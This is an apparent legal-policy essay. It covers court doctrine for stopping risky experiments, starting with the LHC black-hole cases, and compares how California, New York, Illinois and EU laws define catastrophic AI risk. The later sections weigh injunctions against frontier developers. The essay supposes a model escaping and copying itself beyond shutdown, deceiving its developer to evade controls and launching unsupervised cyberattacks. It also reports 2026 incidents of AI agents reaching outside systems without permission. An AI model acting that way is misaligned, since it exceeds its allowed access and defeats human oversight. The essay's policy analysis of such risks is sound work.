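In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Johnson (2009) makes the most detailed attempt to work out what a court should have done. He thought a better-prepared plaintiff might find a court with jurisdiction over CERN, for example in Illinois, where the Fermilab laboratory was to process much of the collider's data. He found that three standard legal tools would fail a judge who had to decide the case.

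He began with the "serious questions" version of the preliminary-injunction test, which the Ninth Circuit also used in *Cottrell*. The balance of hardships is easy to judge, because idling thousands of workers and delaying discoveries by years would be minor compared with losing the planet. The decision therefore depends on whether the questions are serious, and a judge might have ten days to decide that. One of CERN's theorists suggested that even well-educated physicists from other fields might not follow Giddings and Mangano's paper.

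Judges normally screen expert witnesses on difficult science under *Daubert*, a Supreme Court ruling. They consider whether a theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether it is generally accepted. Johnson argued that nobody could test the theory of a planet-eating black hole without risking the planet. Running the collider safely for a year would not disprove the theory, because a black hole might be growing slowly. Peer review favoured CERN, but other physicists had also scrutinised its critics' papers online. General acceptance strongly favoured CERN, but the plaintiffs complained that particle physicists had misjudged the risk of their own experiment.

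Johnson is right that physicists with careers at stake should not have the final say. But he goes too far in saying that general acceptance means almost nothing, because many scientists who understand the argument do not depend on CERN. The safety case is also more testable than he suggests. Without running the collider, astronomers can check whether the white dwarfs in the argument exist and have the necessary mass and age.

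### Multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous loss

The third tool is cost-benefit analysis. Judge Posner, who wrote the error-cost formula for injunctions, had applied it to the Long Island collider. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting, and assumed a one-in-a-million chance of it over ten years, which gave an expected loss of $500 million. He expected benefits of $2.1 billion and other costs of $1.7 billion, so the project had a net expected loss of $100 million.

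Johnson replaced two of these guesses with others that he thought equally plausible. He raised the benefits to $3 billion and cut the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, which gave the project a net benefit of $1.1 billion. He seems to have forgotten that Posner doubled the total to allow for future generations. With the doubling, the net benefit would be about $950 million. Studies of the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs suggest a far higher value than either figure, about $5 million per life. Johnson also calculated a value for everyone who might live before the Sun destroys the Earth, using $129,000 for each year of life and a steady population of six billion.

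| Value of the loss | Expected loss at a one-in-a-million risk | Expected loss at a one-in-a-trillion risk |
|---|---|---|
| $500 trillion (Posner) | $500 million | $500 |
| $30 quadrillion ($5 million for each person alive) | $30 billion | $30,000 |
| $3.87 septillion (five billion years of future lives) | $3.87 quintillion | $3.87 trillion |
| Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

On the third valuation, the expected loss from a one-in-660-trillion risk would equal the cost of building the LHC. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero is enough to stop the experiment. Giddings and Mangano had concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", and Johnson noted that the decision would then depend on whether this means zero or only very close to zero. At the other extreme, American law awards damages for the suffering before a death and the losses of surviving relatives,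 but not for death itself, so a quick end of the world would be valued as no loss.

Johnson concluded that cost-benefit analysis is of little help in the case. It may be slightly more useful than that, because in the first two rows of the table a one-in-a-trillion risk is clearly acceptable. The method fails when a judge counts billions of years of future lives, or cannot tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk.

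A rule that requires harm to be likely avoids this problem but has the opposite flaw. If an experiment had a 10% chance of killing eight billion people, the expected toll would be 800 million deaths, yet a court applying *Winter* would probably refuse a preliminary injunction because the harm was unlikely. The same court could protect one old oak that a neighbour was certain to cut down. Johnson's approach would face the same obstacle even in courts that use a sliding scale.

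He did find a precedent for stopping an unlikely disaster. In *Harris Stanley Coal* (1946), a railway company sued to stop a mine from removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside. The trial judge refused, partly because a landslide would kill people only if it hit a passing train. The Sixth Circuit reversed him, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that rule would also prohibit running trains, since they occasionally kill people. The case was also easier than the collider case because the trial judge had found that some slipping was probable. Everyone understood how a landslide could kill passengers, whereas physicists doubted that the collider could produce a dangerous black hole.

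### Judging the scientists instead of the physics

Johnson proposed that judges should examine how far they can trust the people who say an experiment is safe. He suggested four lines of inquiry:

- whether the underlying theory is new or still changing
- how likely the safety studies are to contain mistakes
- whether group pressure or wishful thinking could have affected the scientists' judgment
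- whether the assessors have a personal interest in the result

The safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but two years later new theories implied that the LHC might. A 2003 report argued that any black holes would evaporate, but a respected theorist later questioned that. In 2008 a further argument relied on the survival of white dwarfs. These changes look bad for CERN, but they also show physicists looking for flaws in their own case and trying to fix them.

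For the second inquiry, Johnson used work by the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. They pointed out that an expert's estimate holds only if the expert's argument is sound, so the full risk is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose experts put the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Journals retract at least 6.3 of every 100,000 papers in the life sciences. If that is also the chance that the experts' argument has a fatal flaw, and a flawed argument would leave a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster, the full risk is about one in 16 million, over 60 times the experts' figure. The one in 1,000 is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real number. A mistake in a safety study does not make the experiment dangerous, so the real number could also be one in a billion, in which case the flaw would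 make no difference to the risk.

The official safety review of the Long Island collider is a real example of such mistakes. The reviewers calculated that under one set of assumptions the risk was below one in 5,000, and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". Criticism from an outsider, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, improved the study. The reviewers revised the limit to one in 50,000 and stopped trying to say what risk was acceptable. Johnson treats the one in 5,000 figure as a risk the physicists were happy to take, which is a little unfair because it was an upper limit.

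For the third inquiry, Johnson wanted lawyers to question scientists under oath about any doubts they had kept to themselves. Some of his evidence is weak. For example, he thought a CERN theorist was discouraging dissent when the theorist joked about his laser pointer while asking the audience who believed black holes would be stable.

His strongest point is about conflicts of interest. He compared CERN to a drug company that relies on its own employees to declare a drug safe. Cartlidge counts only one outsider on the 2008 safety panel. CERN's spokesman replied that outside scientists had reviewed its work, but one panel member, John Ellis, told Cartlidge that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion". Kent wanted independent experts to assess the risk before construction. Another physicist, Francesco Calogero, proposed a "red team" that would try to prove an experiment dangerous.

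Johnson's questions help show how much weight to give an assurance of safety, but not how likely the disaster is. Many ambitious experiments would do badly on them, because most involve new theory and a close-knit group of specialists who want to go ahead. Johnson thought the case looked "unpromising for CERN" while believing the odds of disaster were very slim. Doing badly on his questions is therefore a better reason to order an independent review than to ban an experiment.

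### A nuclear test and a potato field

Courts had already dealt with two contested new technologies by reviewing how the government had prepared instead of resolving the scientific dispute. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission planned to explode a bomb of about five megatons under Amchitka, an Alaskan island, in a test called Cannikin. Opponents feared earthquakes, a tsunami and leaking radiation, and argued that the commission's impact statement had left out scientists who shared those fears. The D.C. Circuit thought they had raised a substantial question about whether the test was legal, but refused an injunction because the government said a delay would harm national security. The Supreme Court also refused, by four votes to three, and the test went ahead the same day without causing the feared disaster.

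In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld an injunction against what would have been the first planned release of engineered bacteria, because the National Institutes of Health had not properly considered whether the bacteria might spread. University of California scientists had engineered the bacteria to reduce frost damage and wanted to spray them on potato plants, and the agency had approved the experiment. However, the court lifted a wider ban on approving other releases, so the agency could go on considering them individually. Field tests went ahead in 1987.

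Neither court had to estimate the probability of a disaster. The injunction in *Heckler* delayed the scientists, but they could run the experiment after a better review. In Cannikin, the government claimed that the country could not wait, much as the Navy later did in *Winter*. Both challenges also depended on a federal agency being in charge, which was not true of the collider.

### Could anyone stop safe research?

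The best argument against hearing such cases is that anyone can allege the end of the world. If courts decide mainly on the size of the alleged loss, a plaintiff needs only a theory that a judge cannot refute, and can return with a new one after losing. Johnson accepted that courts could become "marionettes" for frivolous objectors. Don Lincoln, a physicist at Fermilab, told Cartlidge that he would hate a project's fate to depend on "a silver tongue instead of a scientific fact".

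Stopping research can also do enormous harm. The physicist Stephen Hawking called the LHC vital if humanity was not to stagnate and eventually die out. That outcome and the LHC creating a black hole that destroys the Earth both seem far-fetched, but a judge who gives infinite weight to one remote possibility cannot fairly ignore the other.

This is a good reason to reject weak claims early, but it does not justify all the barriers in the collider cases. CERN's immunity and the small American share of the cost would have defeated a well-supported claim just as easily. The German requirement is better suited to the problem, because a plaintiff with a credible account of how the disaster would happen could meet it. It is still demanding for someone outside the laboratory, who may need the laboratory's own data to give that account.

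## Catastrophic-harm thresholds in AI statutes

Three American states have passed laws that require AI developers to publish how they assess and manage the risk that their models could contribute to a catastrophe. In California, the first of the three, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York and Illinois later adopted the same definition of catastrophic risk, which is based on casualties and dollar losses, regardless of whether the harm can be undone. Under the European Union's AI Act, reversibility matters for some kinds of harm but not others.

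### What counts as catastrophic in California

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws).

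"Foreseeable and material" sets the required probability, but the law does not define either word or give a figure. A risk can presumably be material without being likely, so the standard is lower than the one in *Winter*, though it is hard to say by how much. A developer that put the chance of a mass poisoning at one in 10,000 could call the risk immaterial, and a prosecutor could reply that no company should take that chance with thousands of lives.

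The size requirement is clearer. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in share value does not count. Without that exclusion, a large company's shares could lose enough value after bad news about its AI product to meet the $1 billion threshold.

All the harm has to come from a single incident. If a model helped ten criminals poison ten people each in unrelated attacks, it would contribute to 100 casualties without reaching the threshold. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

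- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A risk must both meet the casualty threshold and involve a behaviour on this list, because the statute introduces the list with the words "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following". A model's escape therefore matters only if it could foreseeably lead to a loss above the threshold. A model that makes an arithmetic mistake in a bridge design falls outside the definition even if the collapse kills 60 people, because ordinary mistakes are not on the list. Summaries differ on whether both requirements apply. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and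 New York’s RAISE Act*, writes that the definition sets a high threshold and "also" includes behaviours such as evading control, which could suggest that evasion is enough by itself.

SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that is already public in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, such as a textbook but not a rival developer's chatbot. The second is risk from lawful activity by the federal government, which probably includes most military uses. The third is risk of harm involving other software, if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm.

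The definition mainly determines which risks developers have to write about. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their assessments when they release a model, and normally send the state a quarterly summary of risks from their internal use of models. They choose their own danger thresholds, so a company could disclose a large risk and still release the model if its framework allowed it. A company must follow its framework but can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it.

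Under SB 53, a safety employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can obtain an interim injunction by showing reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, without separately proving irreparable harm. The law has no similar procedure for stopping the release of a model.

### New York drops its ban

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a much stronger law, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act. It defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come about through a weapon of mass destruction or through a model committing what would be a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable result of those activities,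 and better design or safeguards could have prevented or reduced the harm.

The bill prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The state attorney general could seek an injunction, as well as fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. To decide whether a risk was unreasonable, a judge would presumably have had to weigh it against the model's benefits and the cost of better safeguards. It would have been hard to predict how courts would apply the ban, but it gave them grounds to stop a release before anyone was hurt.

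Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces "critical harm" with California's broader definition of catastrophe. This lowered the casualty threshold, added evasion of control to the list of conduct, and removed the demanding test for harm that another person inflicts. But the amendment also made the law's preventive measures much weaker by removing the deployment ban and cutting the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

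Gluck still lists injunctions among the remedies, but the amended section on violations provides only for fines. The amended act preserves remedies under other laws, so an injunction might be available under one of those.

New York kept a few rules that are stricter than California's. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and regulators can add reporting requirements. From 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, a large developer cannot operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement mainly identifies the company's owners and contacts, so a developer can meet this requirement regardless of what its model might do.

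### Illinois adds an outside audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies California's definition. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and most of its duties start in 2027 or 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

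These rules address the conflict of interest that Johnson saw in CERN's safety reviews. However, the auditor checks only whether a developer has met the law's requirements and followed its own framework, not whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted law does not require them.

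The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves the public to judge them. The comparison is apt, but it also shows the law's main weakness. People who live in a city that an AI-assisted weapon could hit cannot opt out of the risk the way investors can avoid the shares of a company whose disclosures they dislike.

### "Serious and irreversible" in the EU AI Act

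Under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, an incident is "serious" if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure also counts if it is "serious and irreversible".

The "and" makes this part stricter than Principle 15, which says "or". A week-long national blackout would be serious, but it would not qualify as an infrastructure incident if the power then returned to normal. It could still qualify under another part of the definition, for instance if hospital patients died.

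The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives "irreversible" a fairly broad meaning. Its examples include damage that requires rebuilding, the loss of medical or financial records that nobody can reliably reconstruct, and disabling a power substation that would take years to replace. A new substation would eventually restore the supply, so the Commission counts very slow recovery as well as permanent damage. This is sensible, and courts have mostly done the same. But the draft also lists "contamination of water, soil or air" without specifying an amount or duration, which might include a leak that disperses in a day.

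For other harms, reversibility matters less. A single death meets the threshold by itself. Under the draft, permanence is one of several factors in deciding whether property damage is serious, along with the property's cultural value and the effect on people's livelihoods. The approach to environmental harm is similar.

Reporting deadlines also don't closely follow whether the harm is permanent. Providers have two days to report an irreversible infrastructure disruption, but 10 days to report a death and 15 to report most other incidents. The shorter deadline for infrastructure probably reflects how quickly one failure can cause others. Under a small precautionary rule in the draft, a provider that doesn't know after two days whether a disruption is irreversible should file an initial report anyway.

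The guidance covers only high-risk AI systems, such as some recruitment and credit-scoring software. When it published the draft, the Commission expected the reporting rules to apply from August 2026 (European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025)). The EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

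Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they too have two days to report a serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes someone copying the model's weights (its trained numerical parameters).

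| Law | Type of harm | Size | Probability | Reversibility | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death, serious injury or property damage through listed model conduct | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" risk | No role | Publication, incident reports within 15 days, fines up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Similar, but evading control was not on the list | At least 100 people or $1 billion | "Unreasonable" risk for the deployment ban | No role | Publication, ban on deployment, injunctions, 72-hour reports, fines up to $10 million, then $30 million |
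| RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | No role | Publication, 72-hour reports, a required disclosure statement, fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | No role | Same as the amended RAISE Act, plus annual audits from 2028 |
| EU incident rules for high-risk systems | Harm to people, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | No fixed number | The harm has already happened | Required for infrastructure, a factor for property and the environment | Reports within 2, 10 or 15 days |

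### A repaid loss and a lost model

Suppose a frontier model, acting without human supervision, launches a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion worth of factory equipment. Nobody is hurt, and insurers pay the full cost within a year. The three state laws would count this as a catastrophe regardless of the insurance, because a single incident caused more than $1 billion in losses and unsupervised cyberattacks are on the list of conduct.

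The developer would normally have to report the attack. Its one possible defence would be that nobody could have foreseen the attack, because the reporting duty covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable. If the developer reported on time and had followed its framework, it would face no fine for the damage under the state laws, and the factory owners or their insurers would have to sue under other laws.

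A court asked for an injunction would probably not consider the factories' loss irreparable, since money can replace the equipment. The EU's rules would be closer to the state laws in this case. If the model were part of a high-risk system, its provider would have to report serious harm to property, whether or not insurers paid for it.

Suppose a frontier model copies itself onto computers that its developer cannot find, and experts agree that nobody will ever be able to shut it down. This loss of control is irreversible, but the model has not yet hurt anyone or damaged anything, so a court has nothing to compensate.

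The escape might well create a catastrophic risk under the state laws, because their definitions list evading control. But developers have to report only a "critical safety incident", and most kinds of incident require harm. Loss of control and copying of the weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Without such harm, an escape counts only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that lied to its developer in order to escape could meet that description, but one that simply used an unguarded network connection probably would not, so its developer would not have to report the escape straight away. The 24-hour deadline for an imminent danger to life also applies only to critical safety incidents.

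The state laws thus apply to a loss that money has repaired but may miss an irreversible one. The first version of the RAISE Act would have handled irreversible losses better because it required a report within 72 hours if model weights escaped in a way that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. New York's regulators could restore a similar requirement through their power to add reporting requirements. In the EU, the model's escape would not be a serious incident under the rules for high-risk systems, but the five-day deadline for general-purpose models could apply because the weights had left the developer's control.

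Requiring developers to report an escaped model is easier to justify than fining them for every escape, because a report takes little effort and could give the authorities time to protect likely targets. One possible defense of the state laws, that an escaped model may never do any harm and that regulators would waste time on false alarms, is a fair argument against fines but a much weaker one against reports.

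### Should a catastrophe have a number?

With a numerical threshold, developers and prosecutors can tell when a duty applies. Vaguer tests have divided Australian judges in precaution cases, and the European Commission needed several pages to explain what "serious" means. Checking whether a number exceeds 50 requires no such guidance. A numerical threshold also excludes minor incidents from a system meant for disasters.

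Numerical harm thresholds are most certain after the event, when investigators can count the injured and add up the damage. Before a release, a developer has to predict the harm, and is unlikely to know precisely whether an attack might injure 45 people or 60. A risk assessment therefore depends mostly on the vague words "foreseeable and material". The computing threshold is easier to apply in advance because a developer can measure how much computation it uses.

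Another problem is that, under California's definition, a risk of 51 serious injuries leads to the same duties as a risk of human extinction. Developers may set several levels of danger in their frameworks but are not required to. The definition also does not cover harm to things nobody owns. If a model helped someone release a disease that wiped out a wild bird species without hurting people, there would be no casualties and perhaps no property damage.

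Fixed numbers can also become outdated. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but its review covers only which models and developers the law applies to, not the harm threshold. Agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of the law in their annual reports, which start in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

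Legislators could keep the numerical thresholds and add a separate trigger for irreversible events, such as the escape of a model's weights. The first version of the RAISE Act did this. Its phrase "increased risk" was vague, and developers would have disagreed about when it applied. That vagueness would be a serious problem in a rule that bans a product, but under a reporting rule, a developer that misjudged the phrase would usually just file an unnecessary report.

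## Applying these doctrines to decisions about AI development

Under the three state AI laws, a developer can publish the weights of a frontier model whenever its own safety framework allows it. Anyone can then download the weights, run the model on their own computers and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If the developer instead offers the model as a service, the weights stay on computers it controls, and users only send requests and receive answers. The developer can then block a user, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off.

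Shutting down the service cannot undo all of its harm, because a user who already got help with a weapon still has that help. Publishing the model also has benefits, because researchers can study it without the company's permission and small firms can adapt it without depending on one supplier.

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of its best model. Testers think there is a 1% chance that someone will use them to cause a disaster costing $100 billion, and a three-month delay would cost $100 million. These figures are invented, and real ones would be much less certain.

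### Suits that ask courts to halt development

In 2023, anonymous plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to temporarily freeze the development of OpenAI's products and commercial access to them. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* reports that one of their conditions for lifting the freeze was an independent council to approve uses of the products. In 2025, a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could demonstrate its safety measures, according to the plaintiff's article in Scientific American, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

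Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, mainly over harm to young users and misleading claims about safety. On 28 September it asked for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the injunction would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October.

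On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want to stop the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best on that date. They also want to stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable ones. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and claims that the companies are creating a public nuisance. In a press release published in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, the plaintiffs' lawyer asked the court to act before the risks cause "devastating and irreversible harm".

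By mid-November 2026, no court had ruled on whether to halt development, either on Florida's motion or in the nonprofits' suit. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida's motion was still pending, and Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no ruling in the nonprofits' case. A federal judge's ruling in the Florida case only sent it back to state court, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026).

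Even if the nonprofits won both orders, a company could apparently still publish the weights of its current best model, because doing so would not involve a more capable model. The orders would allow this irreversible step while stopping a lot of reversible work.

### An interim order against publication

Lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted whether anyone could sue before a disaster happens. A state attorney general probably has the best chance. The Florida Attorney General sued under a power to enforce consumer law in the public interest, so harm to the public counts directly. The nonprofits have a harder task. One says it diverted resources from other work to deal with AI risks, which may give it a stake in the dispute, but money could repair this small loss. A Canadian court would consider the danger to everyone else only at the balancing stage.

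The plaintiffs must also show that the harm is likely. For this, the nonprofits rely heavily on statements by the companies' own executives. Their complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. The estimate helps the plaintiffs, but it concerns AI in general, and a judge needs to know what one model might do before the trial. Even a 25% chance would probably fall short of "likely" under *Winter*.

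The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents reached outside computer systems without permission, are better evidence because they actually happened. A plaintiff could reasonably argue that more intrusions are likely. But companies can repair or pay for much of that damage, and it is much harder to show that a mass-casualty disaster is likely. A plaintiff could therefore fail the American test on either kind of harm.

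Money would be a poor remedy if the disaster happened. According to a complaint described in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), Anthropic told the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission in November that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Victims might never collect their damages, which is one of the recognised meanings of irreparable harm. Bray's "no-injunction bond" would also be hard to use, since no insurer could back a bond that large.

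Posner's formula is more favourable to the plaintiff than *Winter*. Suppose the attorney general has a 20% chance of winning at a trial in three months. The disaster has an expected cost of $1 billion, so the expected loss from wrongly refusing an injunction is 0.2 × $1 billion, or $200 million. The expected loss from wrongly granting one is 0.8 × $100 million, or $80 million. Under Posner's formula the judge should therefore grant the injunction, but under *Winter* she would refuse it because neither the disaster nor the plaintiff's success is likely.

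The calculation changes if development can move abroad. If a foreign developer is about to publish an equally capable model, an injunction might prevent only a tenth of the expected harm. The expected loss from wrongly refusing the injunction would then fall to $20 million, and the judge should refuse it. This objection to an injunction is weak when the model is far ahead of its rivals. The judge could also lift the order later if a rival publishes first.

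Florida argues that OpenAI has already agreed to a slowdown. Its motion, quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, calls this "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it". But OpenAI says it wants policies for the whole industry, and supporting a slowdown that includes its rivals is not the same as agreeing to stop alone. OpenAI could also argue that there is no urgency because it has already paused training. The ICJ accepted a similar argument in *Belgium v. Senegal*, but Senegal had made a promise that lasted until the end of the case, whereas OpenAI will decide for itself when to resume.

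Security agencies may ask for deference, as the Navy did in *Winter*, but they would not necessarily side with the developer. Hostile governments can download published weights, so an agency might support an order against publication but oppose one against training. An agency may also be in a dispute with the developer. TPI Media Group reported that Anthropic sued the Trump administration for designating it a national security supply-chain risk. Anthropic alleged that the designation was retaliation for its refusal to let its model be used for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Judges should therefore ask agencies for specific reasons, in a closed hearing if necessary.

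A bigger obstacle is that no statute clearly bans publishing model weights. California's legislature chose to require disclosure, so the companies can argue that a court should not create a ban out of general laws on unfair competition and nuisance. Legislators could solve this by letting the attorney general seek a short-term order against publication. They would also have to tell judges to weigh the severity of harm along with its likelihood, because otherwise a request based on a 1% risk would always fail.

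A 1% risk is easy to allege, but judges could reject the weakest claims by requiring a coherent account of how the disaster would happen, as Germany's Constitutional Court did in the collider case. They could also appoint their own expert, as the court did in *Telstra*. Even without AI expertise, they could check whether the developer had tested the model with its safeguards removed.

### When should the developer have to prove safety?

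Under a precautionary rule, officials could act without waiting for a lawsuit. Preston's test would require the developer to disprove the threat once there was scientific evidence of it. Publishing a model's weights is always irreversible, so a rule that copied the words "serious or irreversible" might apply to every hobbyist's model. Legislators would need to limit the rule to frontier models and require evidence of a serious threat.

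A test in which the model gave non-experts substantial help with a biological weapon would be good evidence of danger, as would an incident in which a closely related model acted outside its developer's control. The law should probably also place the burden of proof on developers who fail to test their models, since they could otherwise avoid it by not looking for danger. Justice Ginsburg raised a similar concern in her *Winter* dissent about the Navy's failure to complete an environmental impact statement before its exercises.

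It is harder to say what the developer must then prove. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the eight states want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. But the nonprofits claim in their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, that there is "no reliable method" to control these systems. If the nonprofits are right, no company could meet the states' condition, and the burden of proof would amount to a ban.

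It would be more practical to ask how much danger publishing a model adds beyond what people can already do with other published models, which a developer could measure with comparative tests. If its model is clearly more dangerous, the developer would have to show that the safeguards still work after skilled outsiders have tried to train them away. A developer offering the model as a service would face a much easier test, because it can block suspicious users and repair a safeguard that fails, so the rule would encourage developers to offer risky models only as a service.

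Keeping an AI model private as a precaution has its own risks. Security researchers may need the published model to find weaknesses before attackers do, and withholding the best models leaves more power with a few companies. Officials would have to weigh these risks against the danger of publishing, as they did with the flooded forest on the Murray River.

OpenAI first responded to the Hawaii suit by arguing that AI regulation is a "political question" for Congress and the president. That argument would be much less persuasive if legislators had enacted a precautionary rule, because judges would then be applying a decision legislators had already made. But the rule would probably face a constitutional challenge. Sokhansanj describes a lawsuit by xAI against a California law that only requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law forces it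 to speak and to reveal trade secrets. A developer could make a similar free-speech argument against a rule that stops it from publishing model weights.

State laws also face federal opposition. The Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado's AI law in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News May 07 2026* (2026). President Trump had already called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a December 2025 executive order, as Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* notes. A federal statute would avoid the conflict between state and federal policy, though the free-speech argument would remain.

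### A freeze until an outside review ends

Section 7(d) of the Endangered Species Act limits commitments of resources while wildlife experts finish their review, and legislators could similarly limit commitments to release model weights while a review is under way. They would first have to decide which step counts as a commitment.

OpenAI and Anthropic provided some evidence in 2026, when both paused part of their work after their agents had reached outside systems. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume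 only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

The August pauses show that developers can stop training and start again. They are weaker evidence of how much a compulsory freeze would harm a developer, since both companies chose what to stop and for how long. Still, a judge could reasonably doubt a developer who claimed that a three-month delay would ruin it.

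The incidents also show that harm can happen long before release. A company can switch off an agent it is testing but cannot always undo what the agent has already done to someone else's computers. Freezing publication alone would not prevent such harm.

| Stage | Can the developer go back? | Sensible rule during the review |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes, though it may lose time and money | Continue, and give reviewers early access |
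| Internal use | It can stop, but may be unable to undo an agent's actions outside the company | Restrict agents' access to outside systems |
| Offering a service | It can switch the model off, but users keep the answers they received | Allow with monitoring |
| Signing a contract to hand over weights | Only if the contract lets it refuse | Require a right to refuse |
| Publishing weights | No | Wait until the review ends |

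The contract resembles the oil leases in *Peterson*, because a party that signs it can lose the power to refuse. Training costs create a problem like the one in the Tellico Dam case, because a developer that has spent a billion dollars will press hard for approval. That pressure is a reason to start the review during training.

The value of the delay depends on how many dangerous models the reviewers catch. Suppose publication would bring $2 billion in benefits and the expected cost of a disaster is $1 billion, so publishing immediately gains $1 billion on average. A three-month review that catches 60% of dangerous models would raise the average gain to about $1.49 billion, even after the $100 million cost of the delay. The review would break even if it caught just over 10% of them.

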